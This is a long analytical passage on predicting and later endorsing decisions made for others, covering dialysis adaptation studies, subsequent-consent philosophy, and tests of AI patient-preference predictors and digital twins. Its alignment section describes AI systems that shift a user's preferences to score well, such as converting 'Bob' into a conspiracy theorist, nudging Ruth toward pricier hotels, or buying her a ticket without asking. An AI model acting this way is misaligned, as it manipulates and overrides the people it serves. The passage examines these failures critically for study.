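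*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) tested this more directly by comparing 49 dialysis patients with 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. The patients were connected to a machine that filtered their blood for about three hours, three times a week. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, and they rated their mood at that moment from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant), so the ratings didn't depend on memory. Participants also estimated their mood in other circumstances.

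| Average mood | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

Healthy people expected life on dialysis to be unpleasant on average, but the patients' moods were mostly pleasant and not measurably worse than those of healthy people. The study was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than 0.23 points. Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, so the sample could have favoured cheerful ones, but patients who had declined reported an average mood of 0.74 on a short questionnaire.

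Riis and colleagues conclude that the patients had largely adapted. *Adaptation and illness severity* describes adaptation as a change in how a person views, experiences or handles a circumstance that stays the same. The kidneys don't recover, but the patient may learn to live with the restricted diet, find ways to pass the hours of treatment, or come to care more about things she can still do. The patients didn't realise how much they had adapted. They thought they would have been much happier without kidney disease, at 1.16, but healthy people averaged only 0.83.

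The few studies that follow the same people before and after a medical change also find errors in their predictions. Van den Bosch, Roos and colleagues (2021), in *Are patients accurate forecasters of their emotional response to medical conditions?*, found only seven suitable studies of any design. In one, 33 people awaiting a kidney transplant correctly predicted that their quality of life would improve, but overestimated how good it would be a year later by 8.5 points out of 100. In another, 54 women about to have a mastectomy without reconstruction ended up about 6 points better off than they had predicted. None of the seven tracked people's predictions through a progressive brain disease such as dementia, where surrogates make many decisions.

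Whether people adapt also depends on their situation. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients for six months after a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. Patients with permanent colostomies adapted, while those whose colostomies might be reversed did not, which fits what Gilbert and Ebert found about irreversible outcomes. A surrogate who assumes that people adapt to everything could therefore be as wrong as one who overlooks adaptation.

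### Other explanations for the gap

Patients and healthy people may mean different things by the same words. Someone who has been very ill might call a day "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call it "slightly pleasant". If so, patients could feel worse than healthy people but report similar moods.

Riis and colleagues couldn't rule this out in their own data, but they doubted it because other research had found a larger gap when the points on the scale were clearly defined. The colostomy research that van den Bosch and colleagues review provides another check, because it used months, which are the same length for everyone. People said how many months of life they would give up to live without a colostomy. On average, current patients would give up 19 months, people in the general population 44, and former patients 43. The former patients had lived with a colostomy, so experience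 of a condition doesn't guarantee an accurate view of it later.

Patients may also have lowered their standards. *A study of the opinions of Swedish healthcare personnel regarding acceptable outcome* argues that stroke survivors who consent in retrospect may have adapted to a disability they would once have found unacceptable, and "recalibrated" what they expect from life. In that case their approval is sincere, but it is weak evidence of what they would have chosen beforehand.

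Another possibility is that healthy people imagine the wrong condition. Someone who hears "dialysis" may picture constant pain, or think only about the machine and forget the four days a week without it. Riis and colleagues gave both groups the same written description. Patients who imagined living as it described predicted a mood of 0.63, close to the 0.61 they gave for their own typical week, so the description was fair. Healthy people may still have pictured something worse from it.

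Healthy people may overlook adaptation, which would explain part of the gap between their estimates and patients' own. *Decision-making strategies* cites an experiment in which asking people to think about how they might adapt to a chronic illness or disability narrowed this gap but did not close it. Healthy people's memories probably account for a little more of the gap, because they recalled their own week as worse than it had been and may judge other people's lives with the same pessimism.

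### Refusing treatment the patient would have endorsed

Suppose a daughter has to decide whether her unconscious father should start dialysis. Like the healthy volunteers, she imagines that his days would be slightly unpleasant on average, and she refuses because she doesn't want to put him through years of that. If she had agreed and he had adapted as the patients in the study did, most of his days would have been pleasant, and he might have been glad of her decision.

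Knowing him well may not prevent the mistake, because when he was healthy he probably pictured dialysis much as she does. If he told her he would never want it, she can predict his stated choice correctly and still refuse a treatment he would have endorsed later. Sudore and Fried (2010), in *Redefining the “Planning” in Advance Care Planning*, report that patients often can't imagine coping with a disability and say they would forgo aggressive treatment. Once they live with the disability, they are often more willing to accept even invasive treatment with limited benefit, though some decide that comfort matters more.

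Sudore and Fried suggest that doctors remind patients of changes they once said they couldn't accept and ask whether they still feel that way. If the father said at 65 that he couldn't bear to give up driving, and at 70 hardly misses it, his daughter has some evidence about how he adapts. It is weaker evidence of how he would adapt to a severe stroke, which may damage the abilities he would need to do so.

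People want more from life than pleasant moods. The father may care more about independence, or about not being a burden, and might reasonably refuse dialysis even if he knew he would be cheerful on it.

Follow-up studies are much better at revealing unwanted treatment than unwanted refusals. If doctors treat a patient who would rather have died, he may survive to tell a researcher so. If they withhold treatment from someone who would have been glad of it, he usually dies, and nobody can ask him. Kiphuth and colleagues could ask only the relatives of the dead, and they asked about treatment the patients had received. A doctor who learns only from survivors will hear from people who regret their treatment, but never from those who died because she was too pessimistic about the life they would have had.

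## Arguments over what later approval can justify

Suppose researchers could ask every patient, including those who died, and nine in ten said their doctors had been right to treat them. Doctors would then know how the next patient was likely to feel afterwards, but they would still need an argument that this prediction gives them the right to treat her without her agreement.

The usual argument goes like this, with Ruth's ticket as the example:

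1. Ruth will later judge that the assistant was right to buy the ticket.
2. By then she will be a better judge than she is on Tuesday night, because she will know more.
3. So the assistant may buy it now without asking her.

Philosophers worked out most of this in debates about paternalism, which Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) defines roughly as interfering with people's liberty for their own good. (He is not the Ronald Dworkin of the dementia debate.) His examples include laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets and workers save for retirement. John Stuart Mill objected to nearly all such interference, and Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill's work. The first is that people usually know their own interests best, which may be false in a particular case. The second is that being able to choose is good in itself, even when the choice is unwise. Later approval doesn't obviously answer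 the second argument, since Ruth can agree that the ticket was a bargain and still have lost the chance to decide.

Dworkin suggested that parents may restrict a child if the child will eventually see that they were right. He called this "future-oriented consent" and described the restriction as a wager that the child will come to agree. In 1977, Rosemary Carter developed the idea into a fuller theory of subsequent consent, which also counted people who would consent if asked. In psychiatry, the version Alan Stone named the "thank you" theory is that patients who object to going into hospital will later be grateful that clinicians overruled them.

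### Gratitude and consent

Being glad that someone acted is different from consenting to it. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, imagines a prankster who throws a man's bag into a river, when neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The man can be glad about how things turned out and still demand compensation for the bag. Chwang takes consent to mean not minding, in the sense of giving up the right to complain or demand compensation. A person can also consent without being glad, as Chwang did in giving a student permission, after the fact, to cite an unpublished draft, without ever having wanted the citation.

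This difference is a problem for Stone's theory. *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, a follow-up of psychiatric patients, found that those who had felt coerced did not appear grateful, even if they later concluded that they had needed to be in hospital. Their sense of having been coerced did not lessen either.

Another objection is that the person might die before giving consent. Chwang replies that agents often have to act on reasonable expectations, even about consent given beforehand. A surgeon who has every reason to believe a patient agreed to an operation isn't to blame if someone forged the consent form. This reply is convincing, but it makes the agent's permission depend on the quality of a forecast, so a badly calibrated agent will keep claiming permission it doesn't have.

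Interference may be justified even without later consent. In Mill's example, a passer-by sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him, so he pulls him back. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that the man's later objection doesn't make the interference wrong, as long as the passer-by didn't know he would object, but that it does make any further interference wrong. Similarly, Ruth's complaint on Wednesday wouldn't prove that the assistant should have waited, but it would be a good reason not to buy her next ticket without being asked.

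The hardest case for subsequent consent is a man who has sex with women despite their refusal, because he is confident that they will consent afterwards. Chwang grants that this may well be rape whatever the women later say, and explains that sex needs special rules. That is a good explanation, since a woman's agreement yesterday doesn't cancel her refusal today either. But it means that a refusal at the time can override even a certain prediction of later consent. Chwang doesn't settle where else this happens, and forced medication is an obvious candidate. Ruth's assistant has a stronger case because Ruth is asleep and hasn't refused anything.

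### Approval that the act produces

The first premise can be true for a bad reason. John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist who uses shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical beliefs, after which the patient endorses both the new beliefs and the treatment. Rawls thought this approval was irrelevant. The problem, according to *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015), is that the psychiatrist can only explain why the patient will be glad by citing the treatment.

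Howard nevertheless thinks Rawls moved too quickly, because everything people value has some cause. Piano lessons may cause a child to love music, yet parents can reasonably count on that love when they insist on the lessons. Howard's test is whether the person can later give reasons of her own. Chwang similarly distinguishes causes that work through a person's reasoning from causes that bypass it, such as brainwashing, but does not settle exactly where the line falls.

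Some cases are hard to classify. Howard retells a story about an old circus clown whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. He wasn't brainwashed, and he could probably explain at length why clowning is a fine life, but his father was plainly wrong to break his legs.

Howard's diagnosis uses Jon Elster's idea of adaptive preferences, which people form without realising it to fit the options they have left, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The clown's father closed off most other careers to his son, so the father couldn't know in advance whether his son's gladness would be endorsement or just a way of coping. This objection should trouble the father even if he believes clowning is the best job in the world, because it doesn't assume that a clown's life is worse than any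 other.

But most serious decisions close off some options, and it matters who or what closed them. A stroke survivor who approves of his brain surgery may also have adapted, but his approval isn't suspect in the way the clown's is, because the stroke took away his options and the surgeon left him with more than he would have had if he had died.

An AI assistant could also exploit adaptation in less dramatic ways. People come to terms more readily with outcomes they can't change, so an assistant that aimed only at later endorsement would have a reason to buy non-refundable tickets, even though they would leave Ruth with fewer choices.

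People can also endorse a decision because they wrongly believe they made it, an effect called choice blindness. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph, then asked them to explain the choice. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they defended a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

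A real choice can also change preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their original preference was weak or uncertain.

Ruth knows she didn't choose her flight, so choice blindness may not apply to her. But suppose the assistant's message begins, "Here's the flight you asked for." She did ask it to get her to Lisbon, and she may not remember her exact words. If she then explains why a dawn flight suits her, the assistant has learned very little about whether it should have bought one.

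### Being glad of the wrong choice

The second premise is that Ruth will be a better judge later. She will certainly know more about the outcome, but some of the outcome will be luck. Howard imagines a parent who bets a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be glad of the money without thinking the bet was justified. Similarly, if Ruth meets her future husband in the next seat, she may be glad of that flight for the rest of her life, but the assistant will deserve no credit for the meeting.

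Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, shows that gladness can mislead even without luck or false beliefs. But the reasoning often works. For example, someone deciding whether to finish a paper or go to the cinema may realise that she will be glad tomorrow if she works tonight, and conclude that she should work. Her future gladness is a good sign because finishing the paper is the better choice.

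Suppose a fourteen-year-old is deciding whether to have a baby. She can predict that she will love the child and won't wish that she had waited. That later preference will be reasonable, but she should still wait. Her reason for being glad will be her love for the child, and she can't use that reason now because there is no child for her to love yet. Harman concludes that a preference can be reasonable after a decision without having been reasonable before it, even if the person has learned nothing new in between.

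If the girl waits and has a different child at 25, she will be glad of that too. Harman denies that she should choose whichever outcome would make her more glad, and gives the case of Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Mary would be glad to have avoided that, but she would be far more intensely glad of a fifth child once she loved it. An agent acting for Mary that picked the option with the highest predicted approval would therefore choose the fifth child.

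Harman makes the same argument about parents who decide against a cochlear implant for a deaf baby, on the more controversial assumption that it is worse to be deaf than to hear. Howard rejects this assumption but agrees that the child's later gladness doesn't settle whether the decision was right, because a child with an implant would probably be glad as well.

### Earlier and later selves

Buying a £200 ticket is unlikely to change who Ruth is, but having a child, a stroke or years of dialysis might. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such experiences transformative. People can't fully know beforehand what a transformative experience will be like, and it may change what they care about. Paul asks whether imagining such an experience can ever give someone a reason to have it.

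Howard answers that an agent doesn't need to imagine an experience to predict how someone will feel about it. Hearing parents can ask deaf adults how they feel about their lives, and predict their child's attitude without knowing what deafness is like. This is sensible advice for making the prediction, but it doesn't explain why a person's later judgment should override her earlier one if the experience has changed the values she judges by.

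A person's present and future selves may both have a claim on a decision. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to the values of a person's past, present and future selves, and choosing the option that does best overall. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, also accepts that reasons a person will have in the future sometimes carry authority now. The hard part is deciding how much weight each self should get.

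Deferring to a person's most recent judgment doesn't work, because they may change their mind again. Joel Feinberg suggested relying on the decision a person made most voluntarily, so that a sober refusal outweighs a drunken agreement. Chwang isn't sure this always works. A creature might like wearing its red hat but, in its only five lucid minutes, call the hat demeaning and order everyone never to let it wear the hat again. Chwang has no firm view about whether to take the hat away. Relatives of people with dementia face much the same difficulty.

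### Repairing the argument

Howard's main fix is to predict the principal's attitude to both options. An agent has a good case for acting if the principal would reasonably be glad that it acted and would reasonably regret it if it hadn't. If Ruth would be happy with the £200 ticket and annoyed to pay £300 in the morning, this supports buying. If she would be content either way, or unhappy either way, her future attitude doesn't favor either option and the assistant needs some other reason. Milo in *The Phantom Tollbooth* is an example of someone unhappy either way, because he longs to leave school when he is there and to go back once he has left.

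This rule avoids the cases in which people would be glad whatever happened. Harman suspects the rule could still fail if some experiences make people reasonably regret a choice that was in fact best, but leaves open whether any such experiences exist.

Later endorsement is an especially poor test when one option is death, because a patient who dies untreated never judges the refusal. An agent who relied only on this test could find support for giving an unconscious man dialysis but never for refusing it on his behalf, even if the man had always said he would refuse it.

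Another repair is to count an endorsement only if the person still holds it once fully informed about how it arose. The assistant could tell Ruth that she never asked for a dawn flight, that it chose one without consulting her, and that a later flight was available for the same price. If she still approves, her approval is better evidence. This should work well against choice blindness, because people who learn about the swap have an obvious reason to take back their explanations.

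Requiring later approval to be informed helps less when the act has changed the person's values. The clown knows who broke his legs and why. Rawls's patient may know all about the shock therapy and still be grateful for it. To exclude these cases, an agent would also have to ask whether the person, before the change, would have accepted having her mind changed that way. But a child can't sensibly answer that question about piano lessons, and some adults who needed treatment for addiction would have said no. This stricter test is more reasonable for an AI assistant like Ruth's, because she is a competent adult and it can ask her in advance what it may do.

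### When an AI can change the judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize these problems in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the standard model of an AI system that learns by trial and error, each action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Their model adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which scores taking action *a* in state *s* and ending up in state *s′*. The same action can therefore get different scores depending on which θ is used to judge it, including a θ that the system's own actions produced.

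In the main example, an AI system decides each day whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he goes back to normal. Bob scores each showing at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterward. If we count doing nothing as zero, three days of conspiracy theories score as follows.

| Whose judgment counts | Score over three days | Better choice |
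|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Do nothing |
| Bob as he is each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Convert him |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Convert him |

The last row, later endorsement, gives the system the strongest incentive to convert Bob. If his judgment counts day by day, converting him becomes worthwhile only from the third day. If only his final judgment counts, converting him is worthwhile on the first day, because the calculation leaves out his original objection. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings.

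Pettigrew's weights don't remove the difficulty, because the model doesn't determine them. Suppose the original Bob gets weight *w*, the converted Bob gets 1 − *w*, and both score doing nothing at zero. Three days of conspiracy theories then score −300*w* + 300(1 − *w*), or 300 − 600*w*. The system should convert Bob if *w* is below one-half and leave him alone if it is above.

Always trusting the person as they were at the start is no safer. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, even if he briefly comes to his senses. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, even though he is miserable.

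Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find fault with all of them. One uses the preferences the person would have developed without the AI, which protects Bob but prevents a tutor or therapist from helping someone develop better preferences. The most cautious objective allows a plan only if every version of the person that could come about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. That rules out converting Bob, but it often rules out every other plan too. It also treats doing nothing as a safe default, but doing nothing could cost Ruth £100.

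Good and bad influence can produce the same numbers in the model. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child hates at first and then loves, the scores could stay the same, but Carroll and colleagues say the influence can then seem desirable. Someone therefore has to decide which preference changes are legitimate before a system can use the model. Howard and Chwang were trying to make the same judgment about parents.

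### Reflective endorsement as a limit

Kanwal and Tran build on this model. They make later endorsement one of several limits on what an AI system may do, while it pursues an estimate of the person's well-being. Their measure of reflective endorsement is

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

Here τ is everything that happened, including the system's actions and the changes in the person's beliefs and preferences, and θ_T is her state of mind at a chosen final time *T*. D_refl measures her dissatisfaction when she looks back from *T*, and it is high if she would have preferred some readily available alternative. The threshold ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

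Treating later approval as a limit is safer than treating it as a target, because the system gains nothing by raising approval further once it is within the limit. But the system can still meet the limit by changing the person whose approval counts. Bob's conversion meets it, for example, because Bob has no complaints once he is converted.

Two of Kanwal and Tran's other limits are meant to catch it. One limits how far the person's expected preferences can move, at each step and in total, from what they would have been under a baseline such as minimal intervention. The other requires that the person's factual errors not be expected to grow. Bob's conversion would probably violate both, since it changes him overnight and gives him many false beliefs. An assistant that steered Ruth towards slightly more expensive hotels on every trip, without telling her anything untrue, might violate only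 the limit on total movement.

Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open many of the decisions needed to use these limits. They don't specify how to measure dissatisfaction, how much of it to tolerate or which baseline to use, though they suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline for an educational system. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone whose existing path includes addiction or violence. The system would have to infer the person's preferences and beliefs from what she says and does, and the paper reports no experiment that tests this.

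Even for Ruth's ticket, the result depends on these choices. If *T* is Wednesday morning, her dissatisfaction may be mostly shock at the charge, and if it is a month after the wedding, she may have forgotten the charge. The result also depends on which alternatives count as available. She may have no complaint about a £200 seat if the designers consider only other flights, but she may be very dissatisfied with the same ticket if they include waking her up to ask.

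## Tests of AI systems that predict one person's choices

Relatives' predictions match patients' stated choices about 68% of the time, and some patients have no relative to ask. Researchers have therefore tried to build software that predicts what a patient would choose. Others have tested whether AI models can simulate particular people more generally, which is closer to what Ruth's assistant has to do.

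### Two kinds of patient preference predictor

A population predictor, like the program Shalowitz and colleagues proposed in 2007, predicts a person's choices from those of similar people. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler. In 2014 they suggested surveying many people about their backgrounds, health, values and preferences in hypothetical medical situations. The results might show, for example, that 70% of people who share an unconscious woman's age, religion and education would refuse a breathing machine.

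Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group. Another woman with the same details would get the same estimate, even if she had spent her life campaigning against assisted dying and the patient had campaigned for it. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a personal predictor, or P4. Its developers would fine-tune a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, by training it further on the patient's own emails, blog posts, medical records or answers to questions. A simpler method is to put this material into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. Most of the tests so far have used this simpler method.

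### Tests on medical choices

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on health and ageing. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added more about the person's preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained each model on four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest. All three models predicted better than the participants' partners did, and the highest average accuracy was 70.6%.

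Even the third model learned from other people's answers, so it is closer to a population predictor with better information than to a P4. The 70.6% score, like surrogates' scores, means little unless we know how many people gave the most common answer. Scoring higher than the partners doesn't show that a model does better than always guessing that answer, because surrogates often do worse than such a guess.

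In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They created 50 synthetic patients from the real answers of people who had had cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments, which differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, cost and limits on health. For each patient, GPT-4 was given 28 choices and predicted the other 20. It was right 70.5% of the time (uncertainty range 68.3% to 72.7%), compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate experiment, its accuracy was 53% with five example choices and 64% with ten, and adding more examples helped little.

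Cheng and colleagues describe this accuracy as comparable to that of surrogates. But the AI system was given 28 of the person's decisions about the same kind of treatment, and a surrogate, such as a daughter deciding for her father, rarely has that information. A fairer comparison would be with a simple statistical model that learns from the same examples.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) made that comparison for people's decisions about who should receive a donor kidney. Showing language models 20 of a person's decisions did little or nothing to improve their predictions of the others. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy when people had to choose and 76% when they could also be undecided. So the examples contained enough information, but the language models didn't use it well. If Ruth's assistant has a list of her past bookings, it might predict her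 choices better by fitting a simple model to the list than by just reading it.

The highest score, 86.7%, comes from a different kind of test. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), 15 people in Singapore were asked to train an agent based on GPT-4o to make resuscitation decisions for them. Each person went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness with relatives disagreeing about what to do. Participants agreed with 65 of the agent's 75 decisions.

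This is momentary approval, because participants were responding to the agent's answer. Someone without a strong preference could easily have accepted either answer. To test prediction, the researchers would have needed to record each person's decision before showing them the agent's. The study is more useful as evidence of what people wanted from such an agent. Some wanted help thinking through their choices, while others wanted an advocate to defend their wishes or a proxy whose decisions a human would approve. Six of the 15 couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them, so without an agent, a stranger may have to.

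### Simulating a thousand people

The best-known test of simulated individuals involves survey answers rather than medical choices. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and again two weeks later. In the revised version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read material about one person at a time and predicted that person's answers to 150 survey questions.

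| Basis for the prediction | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The person's short description of themselves | 59.7% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Compared with always giving the most common answer, using demographic facts raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, while using the interview raised it by ten. A much shorter interview would have kept most of that gain, since accuracy was still 67.1% when the researchers removed 80% of each transcript at random.

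Other writers often report that Park's simulations were 85% accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure comes from an earlier version of the study and is the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. In the revised version, the interview simulations matched 69.4% of people's answers and people repeated 79.5% of their own, which gives an adjusted score of 87%. Always giving the most common answer would score 75%, so the simulations improve on that by 12 percentage points, a much smaller gain than the 87% suggests.

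The interviews didn't help predict decisions about money. Participants played five economic games for real stakes, including one in which they decided how much money to share with another person. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on interviews and surveys missed people's choices by an average of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for simulations based on demographic facts and 0.28 for predicting the group's average choice for everyone. The simulated players came closer than the real ones to the choices that would earn the most money. An assistant could therefore know Ruth's opinions in detail and still overestimate how much she cares about saving £100.

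### Digital twins in unfamiliar situations

A digital twin is a model built to answer as a particular person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins on questions unlike those used to build them. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions about personality, finances, reasoning and other subjects. The researchers then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, online privacy and sharing misinformation. They compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes.

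Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. The correlation measures how well the twins distinguish people who give high answers from people who give low ones.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
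| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers made the twins no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did, but they improved the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while the twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is wrong by one point, but the twins' predictions show which person feels less in control. That could help a researcher compare people, but it is less useful to an agent that has to know whether its one principal would say yes.

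Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation they found with any set-up was 0.23.

Park's results are more encouraging than Peng's, partly because the task was easier. Park and colleagues predicted answers to survey questions, often from answers to other questions in the same survey, while Peng's participants took part in new studies. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the questions. Their 72.8% counts exact matches, so it isn't comparable with Peng's 0.748. If Ruth books flights every month, predicting her next booking is more like Park's test, while predicting her reaction the first time anyone buys something without asking her is more like Peng's.

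### When a model's defaults replace the person's preferences

Relatives often project their own wishes onto a patient. The closest equivalent in a language model is a prediction that stays too near the model's default answers, which are the ones it gives when it has no information about the user.

Peng and colleagues found that digital twins' answers were closer to the model's default answers (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the answers of the people they represented (0.252). The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

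A forecaster who knows little about someone should stay close to a typical answer, so even good predictions vary less than the people they describe. These figures alone therefore don't prove that the twins made a mistake. A stronger sign is that the twins were wrong in consistent directions. They trusted other people more than their humans did, accepted hiring by algorithm more readily, and knew the right answers to factual questions that people got wrong. Those errors don't cancel out across users, and a developer who assumes they do will misjudge nearly everyone in the same way.

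More information about a person can make simulations of them less generic. Park and colleagues compared simulations of 200 people with the answers Claude gave when given no information about them. Simulations based on demographic facts matched these generic answers 75% of the time and the person's own answers 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's own 73% of the time.

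A model can also be told what someone wants and barely act on it. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four models two medical cases, one on cancer and one on heart disease, and added statements such as a patient's wish to put quality of life before length of life. Each model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0, so a patient's treatment could depend on which model the hospital used.

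All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible change. (Basu also gives a range of 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit the paper's other figures.) When the values implied a direction, Gemini 3 Pro's ratings moved that way in 62.5% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in all of them. Requiring GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning made its ratings slightly less responsive to them.

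The study used only two cases, so these differences between models are rough. No real patient said how far the recommendation should have moved, and a small change may be right when one treatment is clearly better. But the study shows that a model's statement that it considered the patient's wishes is poor evidence that they affected its advice.

Models may also rate their users too favorably. *PACIFIC* (2026) describes a test in which a model inferred people's personality traits from their stated preferences. It identified every high score but only 0% to 40% of low ones, such as a low score for openness in someone who prefers routine. The paper suggests the cause is training on human ratings, which may teach models to treat low scores as insulting. The model did much better when it judged abstract answer choices instead of users' preferences (86%, compared with 54.5% overall), which fits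 this explanation but doesn't prove it. An assistant with this bias might keep offering Ruth interesting new hotels when she wants the one she stayed in last year.

The opposite mistake is to apply a known preference to a decision it isn't relevant to. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes a lively home full of guests and asks what to buy for a moody cat. The stored preference made words such as "reunion" and "lively" much more likely to appear in the answer, although a moody cat may well want fewer guests. Giving a model more information about someone therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions, because the model may use facts that don't matter to the decision.

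### Predicting choices and predicting satisfaction

These tests compare predictions with what people chose or said, and none measures whether someone who lived with the result was glad of it. Researchers have trained other models to predict how patients will rate their quality of life after treatment. These predictions can be checked only with patients who are well enough to answer, and a patient may rate her life highly without agreeing that the decision was right.

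Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, suggest studying people who turned out to be about to lose the capacity to decide. Researchers could predict these patients' preferences using only information from before the loss, then compare the predictions with what the patients had wanted shortly beforehand and, if they recovered, with what they said afterwards. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that recovered patients may no longer want what they wanted before, but researchers measuring later endorsement need to know about that change too.

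Old information makes the problem worse. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. It warns that a model may predict what a patient wants now for a future illness instead of what she will want when the time comes. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, calls treating outdated values as current the "frozen self" error, and recommends dating each statement of a patient's values. Dates would help a model detect that a patient has changed her mind, but not predict that she would change it after another year of illness.

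### Whether a personal predictor adds anything

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personal predictors face a dilemma. Suppose Alice is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. If she messaged a friend a month ago that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and dependent on a machine, her family can read the message and doesn't need a prediction. If she never wrote anything relevant, the predictor has to rely on patterns in other people's writing. It would then be no more personal than a population predictor, but might sound like Alice.

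Alice's messages could also conflict. Marchegiani imagines that she belonged for most of her life to a church that opposed withdrawing life support, but recently confided doubts to a friend. A fine-tuned model would probably repeat the view she had expressed most often. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would show the family Alice's own words for and against treatment, with dates and sources. The tool would preserve the context, but it could also reveal an affair or leave the family unable to decide.

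The dilemma leaves out indirect evidence of what a person would decide. In Park's study, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave the model some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, it could infer that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. Marchegiani might object that this relies on what is generally true of students, but relatives reason in the same way, and few people would accuse them of ignoring the individual.

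Finding what a patient said about their wishes may not be enough either. In Ditto's randomized trial, surrogates who had just read the patient's advance directive predicted the patient's choices no better than those who hadn't. A search tool would give families similar material and leave them to interpret it, so it needs testing as much as a predictor does.

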